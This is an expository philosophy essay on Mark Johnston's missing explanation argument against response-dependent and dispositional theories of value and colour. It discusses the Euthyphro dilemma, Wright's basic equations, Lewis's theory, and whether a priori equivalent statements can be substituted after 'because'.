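# The missing explanation argument against response-dependent accounts of value

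## What a response-dependent account of value says

A response-dependent account of value says that a thing's goodness is its power to draw a certain response, such as approval or desire, from certain people in certain conditions. Such accounts are modelled on an old view of colours and tastes, which holds that sugar is sweet because of how it tastes to us. In the early 1990s the philosopher Mark Johnston raised what is now called the missing explanation argument against these accounts. If a thing's goodness is just its power to win approval, he argued, it is hard to see how people could approve of it because it is good. Judging this objection requires a fairly exact idea of what the accounts claim and why people hold them.

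### The question in the *Euthyphro*

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks Euthyphro, a confident religious expert, what holiness is (translators also write "piety"). In the translation on Perseus, Euthyphro answers that the holy is what is dear to the gods. Socrates objects that the gods quarrel, especially about right and wrong, so the same act might please Zeus and offend Cronus and would then be both holy and unholy. They then redefine the holy as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love holy things because they are holy, or whether those things are holy because the gods love them.

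Euthyphro says that the gods love them because they are holy, and Socrates uses this reply against the definition. A carried thing, he says, is a carried thing because someone carries it; nobody carries it because it is a carried thing. In the same way, what is dear to the gods is dear to them because they love it. If being holy and being dear to the gods were one and the same, we could swap them, and it would follow that the gods love what is dear to them because it is dear to them, which is backwards. So the two must differ. Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to holy things and has left out what holiness is. (Johnston's argument also turns on swapping supposed equivalents after the word "because".)

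Someone who thinks that the gods recognise an independent holiness can accept that a thing is holy if and only if all the gods love it, and so can someone who thinks that their love creates its holiness. They disagree about which side of the "if and only if" determines the other. Crispin Wright, the philosopher who did most to turn the old puzzle into a test, calls this the order of determination. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* presents his version as a dispute between Socrates and Euthyphro, with Euthyphro defending the view that the gods' love comes first. In the dialogue, Euthyphro gives that view up as soon as Socrates asks him about it, but it is still associated with his name.

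### Basic equations

Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. According to Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, Johnston applied it to concepts that depend on, or are interdependent with, concepts of our own responses in specified conditions. The course notes *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004) give humorous, fashionable and nauseating as easy cases. Some jokes are humorous and others are not, but whether a joke is humorous plausibly depends on whether certain people would laugh at it.

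Following Wright, philosophers usually spell the dependence out in what he called a basic equation, a statement of the form "x is F if and only if x would draw response R from subjects S in conditions C". For red and for good, the equations run roughly as follows:

- x is red if and only if x would look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
- x is good if and only if x would draw approval from subjects S in conditions C.

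An equation of this form can be true even of a concept that doesn't depend on our responses. Something is square, roughly, if and only if it would look square to normal observers in normal conditions, yet hardly anyone thinks that our eyesight makes things square. Our impressions of shape reflect a fact that was already there, whereas it is at least arguable that how things look to us settles which things are red. Because the equations for square and red have the same form, philosophers usually require two further conditions to distinguish them.

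One requirement is that the equation must specify its subjects and conditions substantially, in terms that go beyond "whatever it takes to get the answer right". The following equation, adapted from one of Yates's examples, fails this requirement: x is square if and only if x would look square to people who can accurately identify shapes by sight, in conditions that favour judging shape correctly by sight. We can know this a priori, but only because we have described the observers as people who get the answer right. Similarly, even someone who firmly believes that goodness is an independent fact can accept that a thing is good if and only if people who unerringly recognise goodness would approve of it.

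The other condition is that the equation must be knowable a priori, meaning that anyone who grasps the concepts involved could work out that it is true without investigating the world. Yates gives an example that fails this condition, keeping the concept square but using conditions that are not rigged to make the equation true: x is square if and only if x would look square to statistically normal people when in plain view and well lit. This may be true, but it took experience to find out how human vision handles squares in good light, and it could have turned out otherwise. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* explains why this should matter. If we can conceive of the equation being false, we can conceive of something that is F though our best responses indicate that it is not, and to conceive of that is to think of whether it is F as already settled independently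 of our responses.

The test is to spell out the conditions and see whether the equation is still a priori. Wright thinks that red passes. His conditions, as given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, don't mention which things are red. They require that the surface be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in the sort of light found outdoors and out of shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day, and that the observer be attentive, clear-headed, normally sighted and competent with the colour concept.

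Solid shapes raise a further difficulty. To tell by looking whether something is pear-shaped, one has to see it from several sides. This takes time, so the conditions must require that the object keep its shape throughout. That requirement presupposes facts about shape that do not depend on our responses. A defender of an equation for good has to watch for a similar problem, because the natural descriptions of a reliable judge of value ("fair", "sensible", "decent") are themselves evaluative.

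The wording "would draw" also causes a problem. A red chameleon sitting in the dark on a green carpet, for example, would turn green in the good light that the equation requires, so it would not look red in normal conditions even though it is red in the dark. Wright responds by putting the conditions first: if the conditions hold, then x is red if and only if the observer judges it red. The drawback is that the equation no longer covers things that nobody is viewing in those conditions.

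### Approving of something and judging it good

So far "response" has covered two quite different things. Compare the equation for good above, whose response is approval, with this one:

- x is good if and only if subjects S, in conditions C, would judge that x is good.

Wright's work concentrates on judgment equations. He thinks responses like amusement and nausea are too crude to capture how our responses bear on subjects such as morality or intention, and that only judgments are fine-grained enough. But a judgment equation uses the word "good" on both sides, so nobody who lacked the concept could learn it from the equation.

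Yates argues that the circle is less vicious than it looks. On the right-hand side, "good" only helps to describe what people judge, and the fact that they judge it is a psychological fact. The property of being good could still turn out to be the power to produce such judgments. But he doubts that anyone could know a judgment equation a priori, since the concept of good cannot be identical with a concept that contains it as a part. According to the 2004 course notes, Johnston had a related worry about Wright's approach. A belief that x is good must have a content before it can determine anything, and if it does, something has already fixed what it would take for x to be good.

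Someone who wants to explain goodness in other terms should therefore defend the approval equation. This requires that a person can approve of a thing without already judging it good. If approving of a thing is just judging it good, the approval equation becomes a judgment equation and has the same problems. This is one reason theorists of value often prefer to talk about desire.

### Concepts and properties

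Johnston's definition is about concepts, while "being good consists in drawing approval" sounds like a claim about a property. Different concepts can pick out the same property. Being water is the same property as being H2O, but people had the concept of water long before anyone had the concept of H2O. Likewise, goodness might be a power to win approval even if the ordinary concept of good doesn't involve approval at all.

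Philosophers differ over whether response-dependence belongs to concepts or to properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Holton as holding that it belongs only to concepts, but by 1998 Johnston was defining response-dependent properties. Yates thinks that most of the talk about concepts is an indirect way of saying that the properties in question are dispositions. To have a disposition is to be apt to produce a certain result in certain conditions. A fragile thing, for example, is apt to break when struck. On this reading, to be red is to have some feature or other that makes a thing look red to us.

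Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, distinguishes this dispositional view from the one he favours. On his view, "red" may name a plain physical property, such as a way of reflecting light. The word names that property and not another because that property gives us the experiences by which we learn to use the word, and this is the only role our responses play. An a priori equation holds on both views, but on Pettit's view redness does not consist in anything to do with us, which puts his view much closer to ordinary realism about colour.

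The difference affects how much Johnston's objection could prove, because the objection is about concepts. Yates notes that the objection, if it works, shows that our ordinary concept of red is not the concept of a disposition to look red, but leaves open whether redness is that disposition. A defender of response-dependence about value could reply in the same way, and would then be offering a theory of what goodness is that reflection on the meaning of "good" could not establish.

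### Lewis's theory

The best-known response-dependent theory of value is David Lewis's. He presented it in 1989 at a symposium with Michael Smith and Johnston, where Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent". The symposium was published as Smith, Lewis and Johnston, *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Smith's contribution lists earlier related views, including those of C. D. Broad, Roderick Firth, John McDowell and David Wiggins. Lewis (1999), *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of Lewis's paper, opens with a rough version of the theory and then gives a more careful one, on which something of the right kind is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. The main task is then to specify what valuing is, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and what sort of necessity the "if and only if" has.

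For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it. Plain desire is not enough, because people want things they do not value. A smoker may crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away; the smoker desires the cigarette but does not desire to desire it. The ideal conditions are those of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person pictures fully and vividly what it would be like for the thing to be real. This specification is substantial in the sense explained above, since it does not mention getting the value right. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, explains that the reference of "we" depends on how widely people share the relevant dispositions. If nobody shared mine, then in calling something valuable I would be speaking only for myself.

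The remaining question is about necessity. Suppose everyone came to approve of cruelty to animals overnight. Simon Blackburn's reaction, which Yates quotes, is that cruelty would not have become permissible and everyone would have got worse. Most people share this reaction. The usual repair is to say that a thing is good if and only if normal people with our actual dispositions would approve of it. Cruelty then stays bad however our descendants feel about it. Lewis says that his theory does not quite imply that values would have been different if our dispositions had been different, "but it comes too close for comfort".

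Peter Railton thinks that the repair goes wrong in other cases. In his example, as Yates tells it, future humans reproduce by cloning and no longer care about biological kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Ethan and Bill. Ed was cloned from Ethan, though neither knows it, and Bill is a stranger whose conversation Ed would find more rewarding. If our present feelings about kinship determine what is good, Ed does better to talk to Ethan, and his contemporaries fail to recognise a value. Railton finds it more natural to say that for people like Ed it is better to talk to Bill. He therefore holds that things are good for a population, much as one thing may be bitter to some tasters and sweet to others. But on this view cruelty is good for any population whose normal members approve of it, which the repair was meant to prevent.

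Lewis also argued for his theory on the ground that it explains how we inquire into what is valuable. He observed that we ignore any supposed possibility that the values differ from what we are disposed to value, and on his theory there is no such possibility. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, denies that we ignore it. Someone can care a great deal about having spotlessly clean surroundings and still doubt that this has much value. Lewis can answer part of this by appealing to second-order desires, if the tidy person would rather not care so much. He has less to say about someone who is content to care and still doubts the value. Svavarsdóttir concludes that Lewis has not made his case for the theory as an analysis of our existing concept, though the theory might be worth adopting as a reform of it.

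### Why anyone would want such a theory

Values are hard to fit into the world that the sciences describe. If goodness is a disposition to produce desire or approval, the difficulty largely disappears, because things plainly have dispositions to affect us, and these are no less real than the disposition of like charges to repel. Yates calls the result a "qualified realism". For Lewis, the advantage is economy, since his theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology and needs nothing that we did not already have reason to believe in. But this secures the existence of values only if people's responses agree well enough for there to be something they would all value. As Smith remarks in his part of the symposium, one can accept a dispositional theory of the concept of value and still conclude that no judgment of value is true.

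Our knowledge of value also becomes less mysterious. We find out about fragility by seeing things break, and on this theory we find out about value in a similar way, through the responses that the dispositions produce in us. Svavarsdóttir says that we normally find out what is valuable for its own sake by getting clear about what a thing is like and then noticing whether it moves us. This is almost exactly the method one would expect from Lewis's equation, and although she criticises his analysis, she counts the fit in its favour.

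The third attraction of a dispositional theory, and the one Smith cares about most, is that it is meant to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict. Moral judgments seem to express beliefs. They also seem to have some necessary connection with motivation, since it would be odd to conclude sincerely that one ought to help and feel no motivation to do so. But motivation involves desire, and a belief about how things are does not by itself guarantee any desire. Many philosophers reject one of these claims. Emotivists deny that moral judgments express beliefs, Philippa Foot (in her work of the 1970s) denied the necessary connection, and McDowell denied that motivation always needs a desire. On a dispositional theory, to judge something good is to have a belief about what one would desire in suitable conditions, so the link with desire is part of what one believes.

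The strength of this link is open to question. Smith allows that someone who is exhausted or in despair can see the good clearly and have no desire for it, so he takes the necessary connection to be that such a person is to that extent irrational. Lewis's version is looser still, and Smith says in a footnote that he is unsure whether it gives the kind of connection he wants. Nolan shows how many steps separate value from motive on Lewis's theory, which says that something is valuable if we would desire to desire it when ideally acquainted with it. People who lack that acquaintance may correctly judge that something is valuable without desiring it, or even desiring to desire it. The theory gives a motive only to people whose desires match their desires about what to desire, in circumstances fairly close to the ideal.

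## Johnston's argument step by step

Socrates refuted Euthyphro by swapping "holy" for "dear to the gods" after the word "because". Johnston swaps the two sides of a basic equation in the same way, and adds a principle about when such swaps are legitimate. The usual example in the literature is red.

### The argument for red

"The road is wet because it rained" may be true or false, and we have to look into the matter to find out. "The road is wet because the road is wet" needs no looking into. Nothing explains itself, so anyone who understands the sentence can tell that it is false. Johnston calls a "because" statement that we can know to be false a priori an explanatory solecism. With that term in hand, the argument runs as follows, in a form close to the one Yates gives it:

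1. It is a priori and necessary that a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions.
2. Some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are red, and this is a true empirical explanation.
3. If two statements are equivalent a priori and necessarily, and one of them gives a true empirical explanation of something, then putting the other in its place does not produce an explanatory solecism.
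4. Putting the right-hand side of the equation in place of "they are red" in premise 2 gives: some things are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions because they are disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. This is an explanatory solecism.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that the statement in 4 is not a solecism, but it plainly is, so at least one of the three is false. Johnston considers premise 3, the substitution principle, secure, though several of his critics do not. If he is right, 1 or 2 must be false. He thinks our ordinary concept of red commits us to 2, so he rejects 1. The argument is named after the explanation in premise 2, which goes missing if we accept premise 1.

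Premise 1 is stronger than the claim that the equation is true. Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of the Colors*, calls a concept response-dispositional if we can know a priori that the property it picks out is a disposition to produce a certain response in certain subjects under certain conditions. The response must involve a mental process, so sweating and digesting don't count. If redness and a disposition to look red are the same property, nothing could have one without the other. Anyone who thinks that red is a response-dispositional concept is therefore committed to premise 1, including its claim of necessity. Yates argues that such an equation could plausibly be a priori only if the thought of the disposition were already part of the concept. Otherwise, it is hard to see how reflection on the concept could reveal the equation.

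Premise 1 also uses "is disposed to look red" where the simplest equations use "would look red". This wording handles the case of a chameleon that changes colour whenever someone is about to look at it. On Johnston's account, the chameleon in the dark is disposed to look the colour it is, but loses that disposition just before anyone can see it. He compares it to a fragile glass cup that an angel would toughen whenever something was about to strike it. The cup is fragile even though it would not break if struck. The argument therefore applies to a fairly careful version of the theory, and a defender cannot avoid it by refining the conditional.

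Premises 2 and 3 include the word "empirical" because a substitution principle that also covered non-empirical explanations would be false. "He is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man" is arguably true, as an account of what being a bachelor amounts to. But replacing "he is an unmarried man" with its equivalent gives "he is a bachelor because he is a bachelor", which is false. Johnston's principle therefore covers only explanations that we need experience to establish, so the explanation in premise 2 has to be of this kind.

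The case for premise 2 starts from a belief that Johnston places at the core of our thinking about colour, that a thing's being canary yellow sometimes causally explains our visual experience of it. He treats this as a condition on colours being visible. If a canary's colour had no effect on how the canary looked to us, we might see the bird but not its colour. This is a good reason to think that particular experiences occur because things are yellow. It is less clearly a reason to think that yellow things have their standing disposition to look yellow because they are yellow, which is what premise 2 requires. Critics have pressed this point, and Johnston answered them in a 1998 paper.

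### An essay and its readers

Suppose that some readers approve of an essay because it is good. To apply the argument, we need an equation for the goodness of essays, with subjects and conditions that do not smuggle in good judgment. Here is a crude one:

- An essay is good if and only if it is disposed to win approval from people who are fluent in its language, know something about its subject and read it to the end without hurrying.

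We can call these people informed readers. As before, approving of the essay has to be something other than judging it to be good. The equation is no doubt wrong in detail, but the argument does not depend on the details.

"Readers approve of the essay because it is good" can mean at least two things. A publisher who predicts that a manuscript will win people over because it is good is making a general claim:

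- The essay is disposed to win the approval of informed readers because it is good.

If the equation is a priori and necessary, we can replace "it is good" with "it is disposed to win the approval of informed readers" in the claim that the essay is disposed to win their approval because it is good. The claim then has the form "p because p", and the argument works as it did for red. Anyone who accepts the equation has to deny that the essay's goodness explains why it is disposed to win approval.

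More often, though, people have a particular occasion in mind:

- The reading group approved of the essay on Tuesday because it is good.

The same replacement now gives "the reading group approved of the essay on Tuesday because it is disposed to win the approval of informed readers". This explains something that happened on Tuesday by a feature the essay had before anyone in the group opened it, so it is not of the form "p because p". The statement could also be false, and we would have to investigate to find out. Even if the essay is excellent, the group might have approved of it to be polite because the author was in the room, or because someone had let slip that a famous novelist wrote it. Johnston discusses a parallel case in which a deranged angel shatters a fragile object for reasons unrelated to its fragility, so the object is fragile and breaks, but does not break because it is fragile.

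So the claim about Tuesday becomes a weak explanation, about as good as "the glass broke because it was fragile", rather than a solecism. We learn from it that the group approved because of the essay and not the company, and that other informed readers would probably respond the same way, but not what the group liked about the essay. Someone might feel that "because it is good" should explain more than this, but that complaint differs from Johnston's and needs its own defence.

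If goodness consists in actual approval, "they approve because it is good" comes down to "they approve because they approve". People often sum up the argument as if this were true of any response-dependent account, but it is true only of accounts that appeal to actual approval. If the essay's being good were simply the group's approving of it on Tuesday, its goodness could not explain that approval. Euthyphro's definition is of this kind, since he says that the holy is what the gods do love, not what they are disposed to love. Modern theories of value nearly always appeal to dispositions, partly because an essay that nobody has read yet can still be good.

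Philosophers have repaired the equation for other reasons, but their repairs don't help with the general claim. If goodness is tied to people as they actually are, the publisher's claim becomes "the essay is disposed to win the approval of informed readers as they actually are because it is disposed to win the approval of informed readers as they actually are." Railton's proposal, to speak of what is good for a given population, gives the same result with the name of the population added. Johnston counts colour accounts of both kinds as response-dispositional, provided that we can know the identity a priori.

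### The versions of 1989, 1991 and 1993

Later discussions of the argument mostly start from two papers that followed Johnston's contribution to the 1989 symposium on value, though some philosophers date the argument to the late 1980s. Premise 3 above comes from the earlier paper, "Explanation, Response-Dependence and Judgement-Dependence", published in 1991 in a collection edited by Peter Menzies. Yates quotes the principle from that paper.

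Johnston's later paper, *Objectivity refigured* (1993), gives the argument in an appendix. According to *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge*, the 2004 course notes, the principle there is roughly that if a statement of the form "q because p" is true, it stays true when p is replaced with something a priori equivalent to it. The notes paraphrase Johnston, so the exact wording may not be his. As paraphrased, this principle is stronger than the 1991 one in two respects. It requires the replacement to produce a truth rather than merely avoid a solecism, and it covers any a priori equivalence, whereas the 1991 principle required the equivalence to be necessary as well.

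The demand for truth matters in the reading group example. Under the 1991 principle, a defender of the equation only needs "they approved because the essay is disposed to win approval" not to be false a priori. Under the stronger principle the statement has to be true, and there is some reason to doubt that it is. *Response-Dependence Theories* explains Johnston's difficulty in terms of causes. We want to say that a thing's being red causes it to look red, but if redness is a disposition to look red, then looking red is a manifestation of the disposition, not a contingent effect of it. If that is right, and if "because" in the claim about Tuesday is causal, then the replacement turns a truth into a falsehood and the argument applies to particular occasions after all. But the stronger principle is also easier to reject.

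The notes illustrate the argument with Wright's equation for red, in which the response is a belief. John believes that a tomato is red because it is red. The notes offer two translations of this and describe both as solecisms:

- John believes that the tomato is red because anyone who had it in plain view, was attentive and so on would believe that it is red.
- John believes that the tomato is red because he has it in plain view, is attentive and so on, and believes that it is red.

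The translation that ends with John's own belief is certainly faulty, since the belief appears in its own explanation. But Wright's equation does not license that translation, because a tomato can be red when John is nowhere near it, so "the tomato is red" is not equivalent to any statement about what John believes. The equation does license the translation about what anyone would believe, which is much less obviously absurd. That translation is comparable to the claim that the reading group approved because the essay is disposed to win approval. The example therefore supports Johnston only if we accept the principle that replacement must preserve truth.

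Pettit's theory, on which "red" may name a way of reflecting light, shows why it matters whether the equivalence has to be necessary. Things that reflect light in that way would still have been red if our eyes had worked differently and they had looked green to us. Unless we tie the equivalence to our eyes as they actually are, it is a priori but not necessary, so the 1991 principle does not apply to it, although the principle in the course notes does. Pettit presents his theory as avoiding Johnston's difficulty, so he has to reject the course notes' version of the principle.

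### The views Johnston attacks

Alexander Miller, in *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995), discusses four views that Johnston takes the argument to refute. One is Euthyphro's view of piety. The argument is strongest against this view, since the gods' actual love is on both sides of the "because".

Another is Hilary Putnam's internal realism, which holds, very roughly, that a statement is true if we would accept it in ideal conditions of inquiry. We would like to say that ideal inquirers would accept that the earth is round because it is true. But if truth is what ideal inquirers would accept, this means that they would accept it because they would accept it. This is a solecism even if we don't distinguish dispositions from occasions, since the thing explained is already what people would do in certain conditions.

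Johnston also attacks Wright's view of intention. People usually know what they intend without having to find out, and Wright explains this by saying that what a person intends depends in part on what that person believes about it. The course notes apply the argument to someone who rightly believes that he intends to go to McGill University tomorrow. We want to say that he believes this because he does intend to go, but this translates as the claim that he believes it because he is attentive, is not deceiving himself and believes it. However, Wright admits that people deceive themselves about their intentions, and that a condition excluding self-deception would be of the forbidden "whatever it takes" kind. So he drops the condition and claims only that, for any given person, we are justified a priori in presuming that the equation holds. This presumption allows exceptions, so premise 1 overstates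 his position by treating the equation as a necessary equivalence.

The remaining target is McDowell's account of value, which models our awareness of value on perception and so makes premise 2 especially hard to give up. If we perceive that an essay is good in something like the way we see that a canary is yellow, its goodness should help explain our response to it. Lewis is not on Miller's list, but the argument clearly applies to him too, since we would like to say that we are disposed to value friendship because it is valuable. Unlike McDowell, though, he does not describe valuing as a kind of perception, and he could deny the explanatory claim without giving up anything central to his theory.

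### Concepts that survive the argument

The argument does not work against response-dependent accounts of some concepts, because nobody should believe premise 2 about them. The standard example is the nauseating. According to the course notes, "he is nauseated by it because it is nauseating" is plausibly not a genuine causal explanation. If so, an equation linking the nauseating to nausea does not eliminate any explanation.

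Johnston makes this easier to accept with a story. On a rough ferry crossing from Melbourne to Hobart, he ate an apricot and felt sick. He thinks that by feeling sick and taking the apricot to be the cause, he learned everything about the nature of the property of being nauseating to him on rough seas. He did not learn what else has the property or what chemistry underlies it, but these are facts about how the property is related to other things. It would be odd to suppose that some further fact, the apricot's nauseatingness, explained its power to make him sick.

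Johnston's other example is more doubtful. Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, quotes him as saying that for an American law to be constitutional is for the Supreme Court not to be disposed ultimately to regard it as unconstitutional. Hindriks objects that a law's constitutionality depends on whether it conflicts with the constitution, and that the justices' dispositions should ideally track this. He thinks the Court settles the matter only where the constitution's text leaves a case open, and then by its actual rulings. If he is right about the ordinary cases, the fact that a law is constitutional looks like a good empirical explanation of why the justices are disposed to uphold it. Johnston's argument would then count against his own example.

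The essay could be either kind of case. A reader who asks why it tends to win approval can expect to hear about its clear argument or well-chosen examples. If "because it is good" is a further explanation alongside these, good is like red and the argument may undermine the equation. If it only means that some such explanation exists, good is closer to nauseating, and a defender can reject premise 2 without giving up much.

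### Concepts, properties and Johnston's reform

Even if the argument succeeds against our ordinary concept of goodness, the property of goodness could still be a disposition to win approval, as Yates notes in the case of colour. The substitution principle applies only to equivalents that we can know a priori. If investigation revealed that goodness is a disposition to win approval, as it revealed that water is H2O, the principle would not let us substitute one for the other after "because", so we could not derive the solecism.

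On this reply, the publisher's claim would no longer be false a priori, but it might still be false. If the essay's being good and its being disposed to win approval are the same state of affairs, it is hard to see how one could cause the other, however we came to know that they are the same. To keep the claim true, a defender would have to say that whether an explanation is correct depends partly on the concepts we use to state it. That may be true of some explanations, but it does not seem true of causal ones.

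According to Yates, however, Johnston himself argues in *Objectivity refigured* that our ordinary concepts are not response-dispositional, but that we should remake some of them so that they are. *How To Speak of the Colors* shows how he thinks such a reform could be justified. He argues there that our core beliefs about colour cannot all be true. We believe that colours help to explain our experiences, and we also tend to believe that seeing a colour reveals its whole nature. But science traces our colour experiences to the microscopic structure of surfaces, ways of reflecting light, or dispositions to look coloured. Seeing yellow tells us almost nothing about surface structure or reflected light. It could acquaint us with a disposition, but the steady colours of things do not look like dispositions, unlike highlights, which shift as we move.

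Because he cannot keep all of our beliefs about colour, Johnston gives up the belief that an ordinary colour experience is completely revealing. More than one theory fits the remaining beliefs, and he chooses between them on practical grounds. We value being acquainted with the colours of things. He thinks vision can acquaint us with colours if they are dispositions to look a certain way and we take our experiences as manifestations of those dispositions, but not if colours are the physical features underlying the dispositions. Yates notes that Johnston later gave up the dispositional theory of colour, partly because of the missing explanation argument.

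A similar reform of "good" would make it mean "disposed to win the approval of informed readers", at least for essays. The publisher would then have to stop saying that the manuscript is disposed to win readers over because it is good, and talk about its argument and examples instead. The reading group could still say that they approved of the essay because it is good, if Johnston's 1992 view of colour also applies to value. On that view, having a disposition normally means having some features or other that would cause the response, so a disposition can explain a response indirectly, through those features.

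## Whether equivalent statements explain the same things

Johnston's argument, whether about red or about good, depends on replacing a statement with an equivalent one after the word "because". *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* describes the argument as convincing if we accept that statements that are equivalent a priori can replace each other in causal explanations, and it calls this principle plausible. There is reason to doubt the principle, but how much this helps a defender of response-dependent value depends on exactly how the principle is stated.

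### The appeal of the principle

Suppose a bridge collapsed because the load on it was twice what it could bear. Then it also collapsed because it could bear only half the load on it. The two statements are true in exactly the same circumstances, and anyone who understands them can work that out. It would be odd to accept one as an explanation of the collapse and reject the other, since both describe the same bridge under the same load. More generally, if two statements describe the same fact, it is hard to see how one could explain something that the other could not.

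Johnston's 1991 principle is weaker than this, since it rules out only solecisms. The new statement can be a poor explanation, or even a false one, as long as we cannot tell a priori that it is false.

The principle would be much less plausible without its requirement that the equivalence be a priori. "The liquid in the glass is water because it consists of H2O" is a reasonable explanation, but replacing "it consists of H2O" with its necessary equivalent gives "the liquid in the glass is water because it is water".

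### Equal sides and equal angles

One reason for doubt is that explaining an event takes more than identifying its cause. Bradley (2012), in *Functionalism and The Independence Problems*, imagines a conductor who is irritated because someone, in fact Bob, coughed. "Someone coughed" and "Bob coughed" report the same event, but if the conductor has nothing in particular against Bob, "someone coughed" is the better explanation because it leaves out a detail that made no difference. The two statements are not equivalent, since somebody else might have coughed, so the example does not test Johnston's principle. But it raises the possibility that equivalent statements also differ in what they explain.

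Philosophers who study metaphysical grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever it holds in virtue of, generally think that equivalent statements can explain different things. A standard example, from Kit Fine, is the set whose only member is Socrates. Necessarily, the set exists if and only if Socrates does. Yet the set exists because Socrates exists, and it seems wrong to say that Socrates exists because the set does. Replacing "Socrates exists" with its equivalent in the first explanation even produces the defective sentence "the set exists because the set exists". But we can know without experience that a set depends on its members, so the explanation is not empirical. Johnston's principle therefore does not cover it, just as it does not cover the explanation that someone is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man.

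For an empirical case, imagine a machine that sorts triangular metal plates. It measures the three sides of each plate and, if they are equal, drops the plate into a bin. (Elliott Sober used a similar machine in the 1980s to argue that logically equivalent predicates can pick out different properties.) A plate has just fallen into the bin, and two people explain why:

- The plate fell into the bin because its sides are equal.
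- The plate fell into the bin because its angles are equal.

In Euclidean geometry, a triangle has equal sides if and only if it has equal angles. This is provable and necessarily true. Suppose a machine measures the sides of triangles and selects those whose sides are equal. The machine can't measure angles, so it seems true that it selects a triangle because the sides are equal, but false that it does so because the angles are equal.

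If that is right, the machine refutes the 2004 version of the principle, in the course notes, which requires the replacement to be true, but not the 1991 version. The statement about angles is a false explanation but not a solecism. We would have to open the machine to find out that it does not measure angles, and if it had contained a protractor and no ruler, the explanation in terms of angles would have been the true one. One could also insist that having equal sides and having equal angles are a single property under two descriptions, and that the statement about angles is only misleading. This seems strained for a machine that works by touching edges, but it would save even the stronger 2004 version.

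### A case that fits Johnston's wording

To refute the 1991 principle, we need a true empirical explanation that becomes false a priori when we swap in an equivalent. Suppose that a match lit because Ann struck it. "Ann struck the match" is logically equivalent to a longer statement: either Ann struck the match and it lit, or Ann struck the match and it did not light. Swapping this in gives:

- The match lit because either Ann struck it and it lit, or Ann struck it and it did not light.

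If this is true, the match lit, so the alternative that holds is that Ann struck it and it lit. On the usual view of grounding, an "either ... or" statement holds because of whichever alternative holds, and an "and" statement holds partly because of each of its parts. So the long statement holds partly because the match lit. If it also explained why the match lit, the match's lighting would partly explain itself, which is impossible. We can work this out without examining any matches, so the sentence is a solecism.

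This reasoning links a causal explanation (of the match's lighting by the striking) to non-causal ones (of a complex statement by its parts), and not everyone accepts that explanations of different kinds form a chain. Someone who rejects such chains can say the sentence about the match is true but absurdly padded. Still, there is a serious case against the principle as Johnston worded it.

Duncan McFarland's 1999 paper *Mark Johnston's Substitution Principle: A New Counterexample?* discusses the principle. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Johnston's argument against subjectivist accounts of a concept relies on this principle, so a counterexample would undermine the argument if it showed that the principle fails in the relevant cases.

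However, the case of the match is not a relevant one. In the argument about red, the replacement turns "S because S′" into "S because S". Johnston therefore needs his principle only where the statement after "because" is equivalent to the very thing it is supposed to explain. For this purpose, a narrower principle is enough:

- If two statements are equivalent a priori and necessarily, neither gives a true empirical explanation of the other.

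Ann's striking the match is not equivalent to its lighting, so the example is not a counterexample to the narrow principle. The triangle example isn't one either, because although "The angles of this plate are equal because its sides are equal" may be a good explanation, it is a geometrical one.

### Why the narrow principle is plausible

An empirical explanation normally rules out other ways the thing could have come about. Bradley relies on this to defend explanations that look empty. In his example, we explain why someone winces by saying that he has the property that causes wincing. Bradley points out that this rules out some alternatives, such as a wizard's spell, a mad scientist controlling his muscles, or his nerves firing at random. The explanation is informative because people could wince for those other reasons without having the property.

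We can compare this with the claim that the essay is disposed to win the approval of informed readers because it is good. If the equation for good is a priori and necessary, the essay is good in every possible case in which it has this disposition. So when we hear that it is good, we cannot rule out any account of how it came to have the disposition.

Johnston's argument also needs the explanation to be empirical, which takes more than explaining a fact we learn from experience. We need experience to learn that a particular man is a bachelor, but not to learn that if he is one, it is because he is an unmarried man. Bradley borrows a method from Rudolf Carnap to divide such claims into two parts. Suppose pain is by definition whatever causes wincing. The claim "pain causes wincing" then combines the claim that something causes wincing, which we have to check by experience, with the claim that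 if something does, pain does, which follows from the definition. An explanation is empirical in the sense Johnston needs only if the "if" part requires experience too. For the essay, that part would be that if it is good and disposed to win approval, it has the disposition because it is good. Given an a priori equation, it is hard to think of an observation that would support or count against this.

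### Miller's reply and Yates's answer

Alexander Miller objects to the substitution principle on different grounds. In *Objectivity Disfigured* (1995), he aims only to show that Johnston is still some distance from refuting the views Johnston attacks, and he returned to the argument in papers of 1997 and 2001. According to Yates, Miller's 1995 objection is that the principle seems plausible only if the equation states an identity of content, so that its two sides mean the same thing. If "the essay is good" just means "the essay is disposed to win the approval of informed readers", we can exchange the two statements. But many response-dependent accounts are non-reductive. They use the equation to show how two concepts are connected, without claiming that either can be defined in terms of the other. Miller thinks that defenders of such accounts have no reason to accept the exchange.

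Yates cites Andrew Howat's defence of pragmatism alongside this objection. Johnston had argued that the pragmatist theory of truth conflicts with how we use the concept of truth, and he proposed revising the concept to rescue what was sound in the theory. According to the abstract of his 2005 paper on PhilArchive, Howat replies that Johnston has misrepresented pragmatism, that it needs no rescue, and that the missing explanation argument against it therefore fails. This kind of reply is important for theories of truth, where distinguishing dispositions from particular occasions does not help. A pragmatist who says only that truth and ideal acceptance are connected has not claimed that they are the same.

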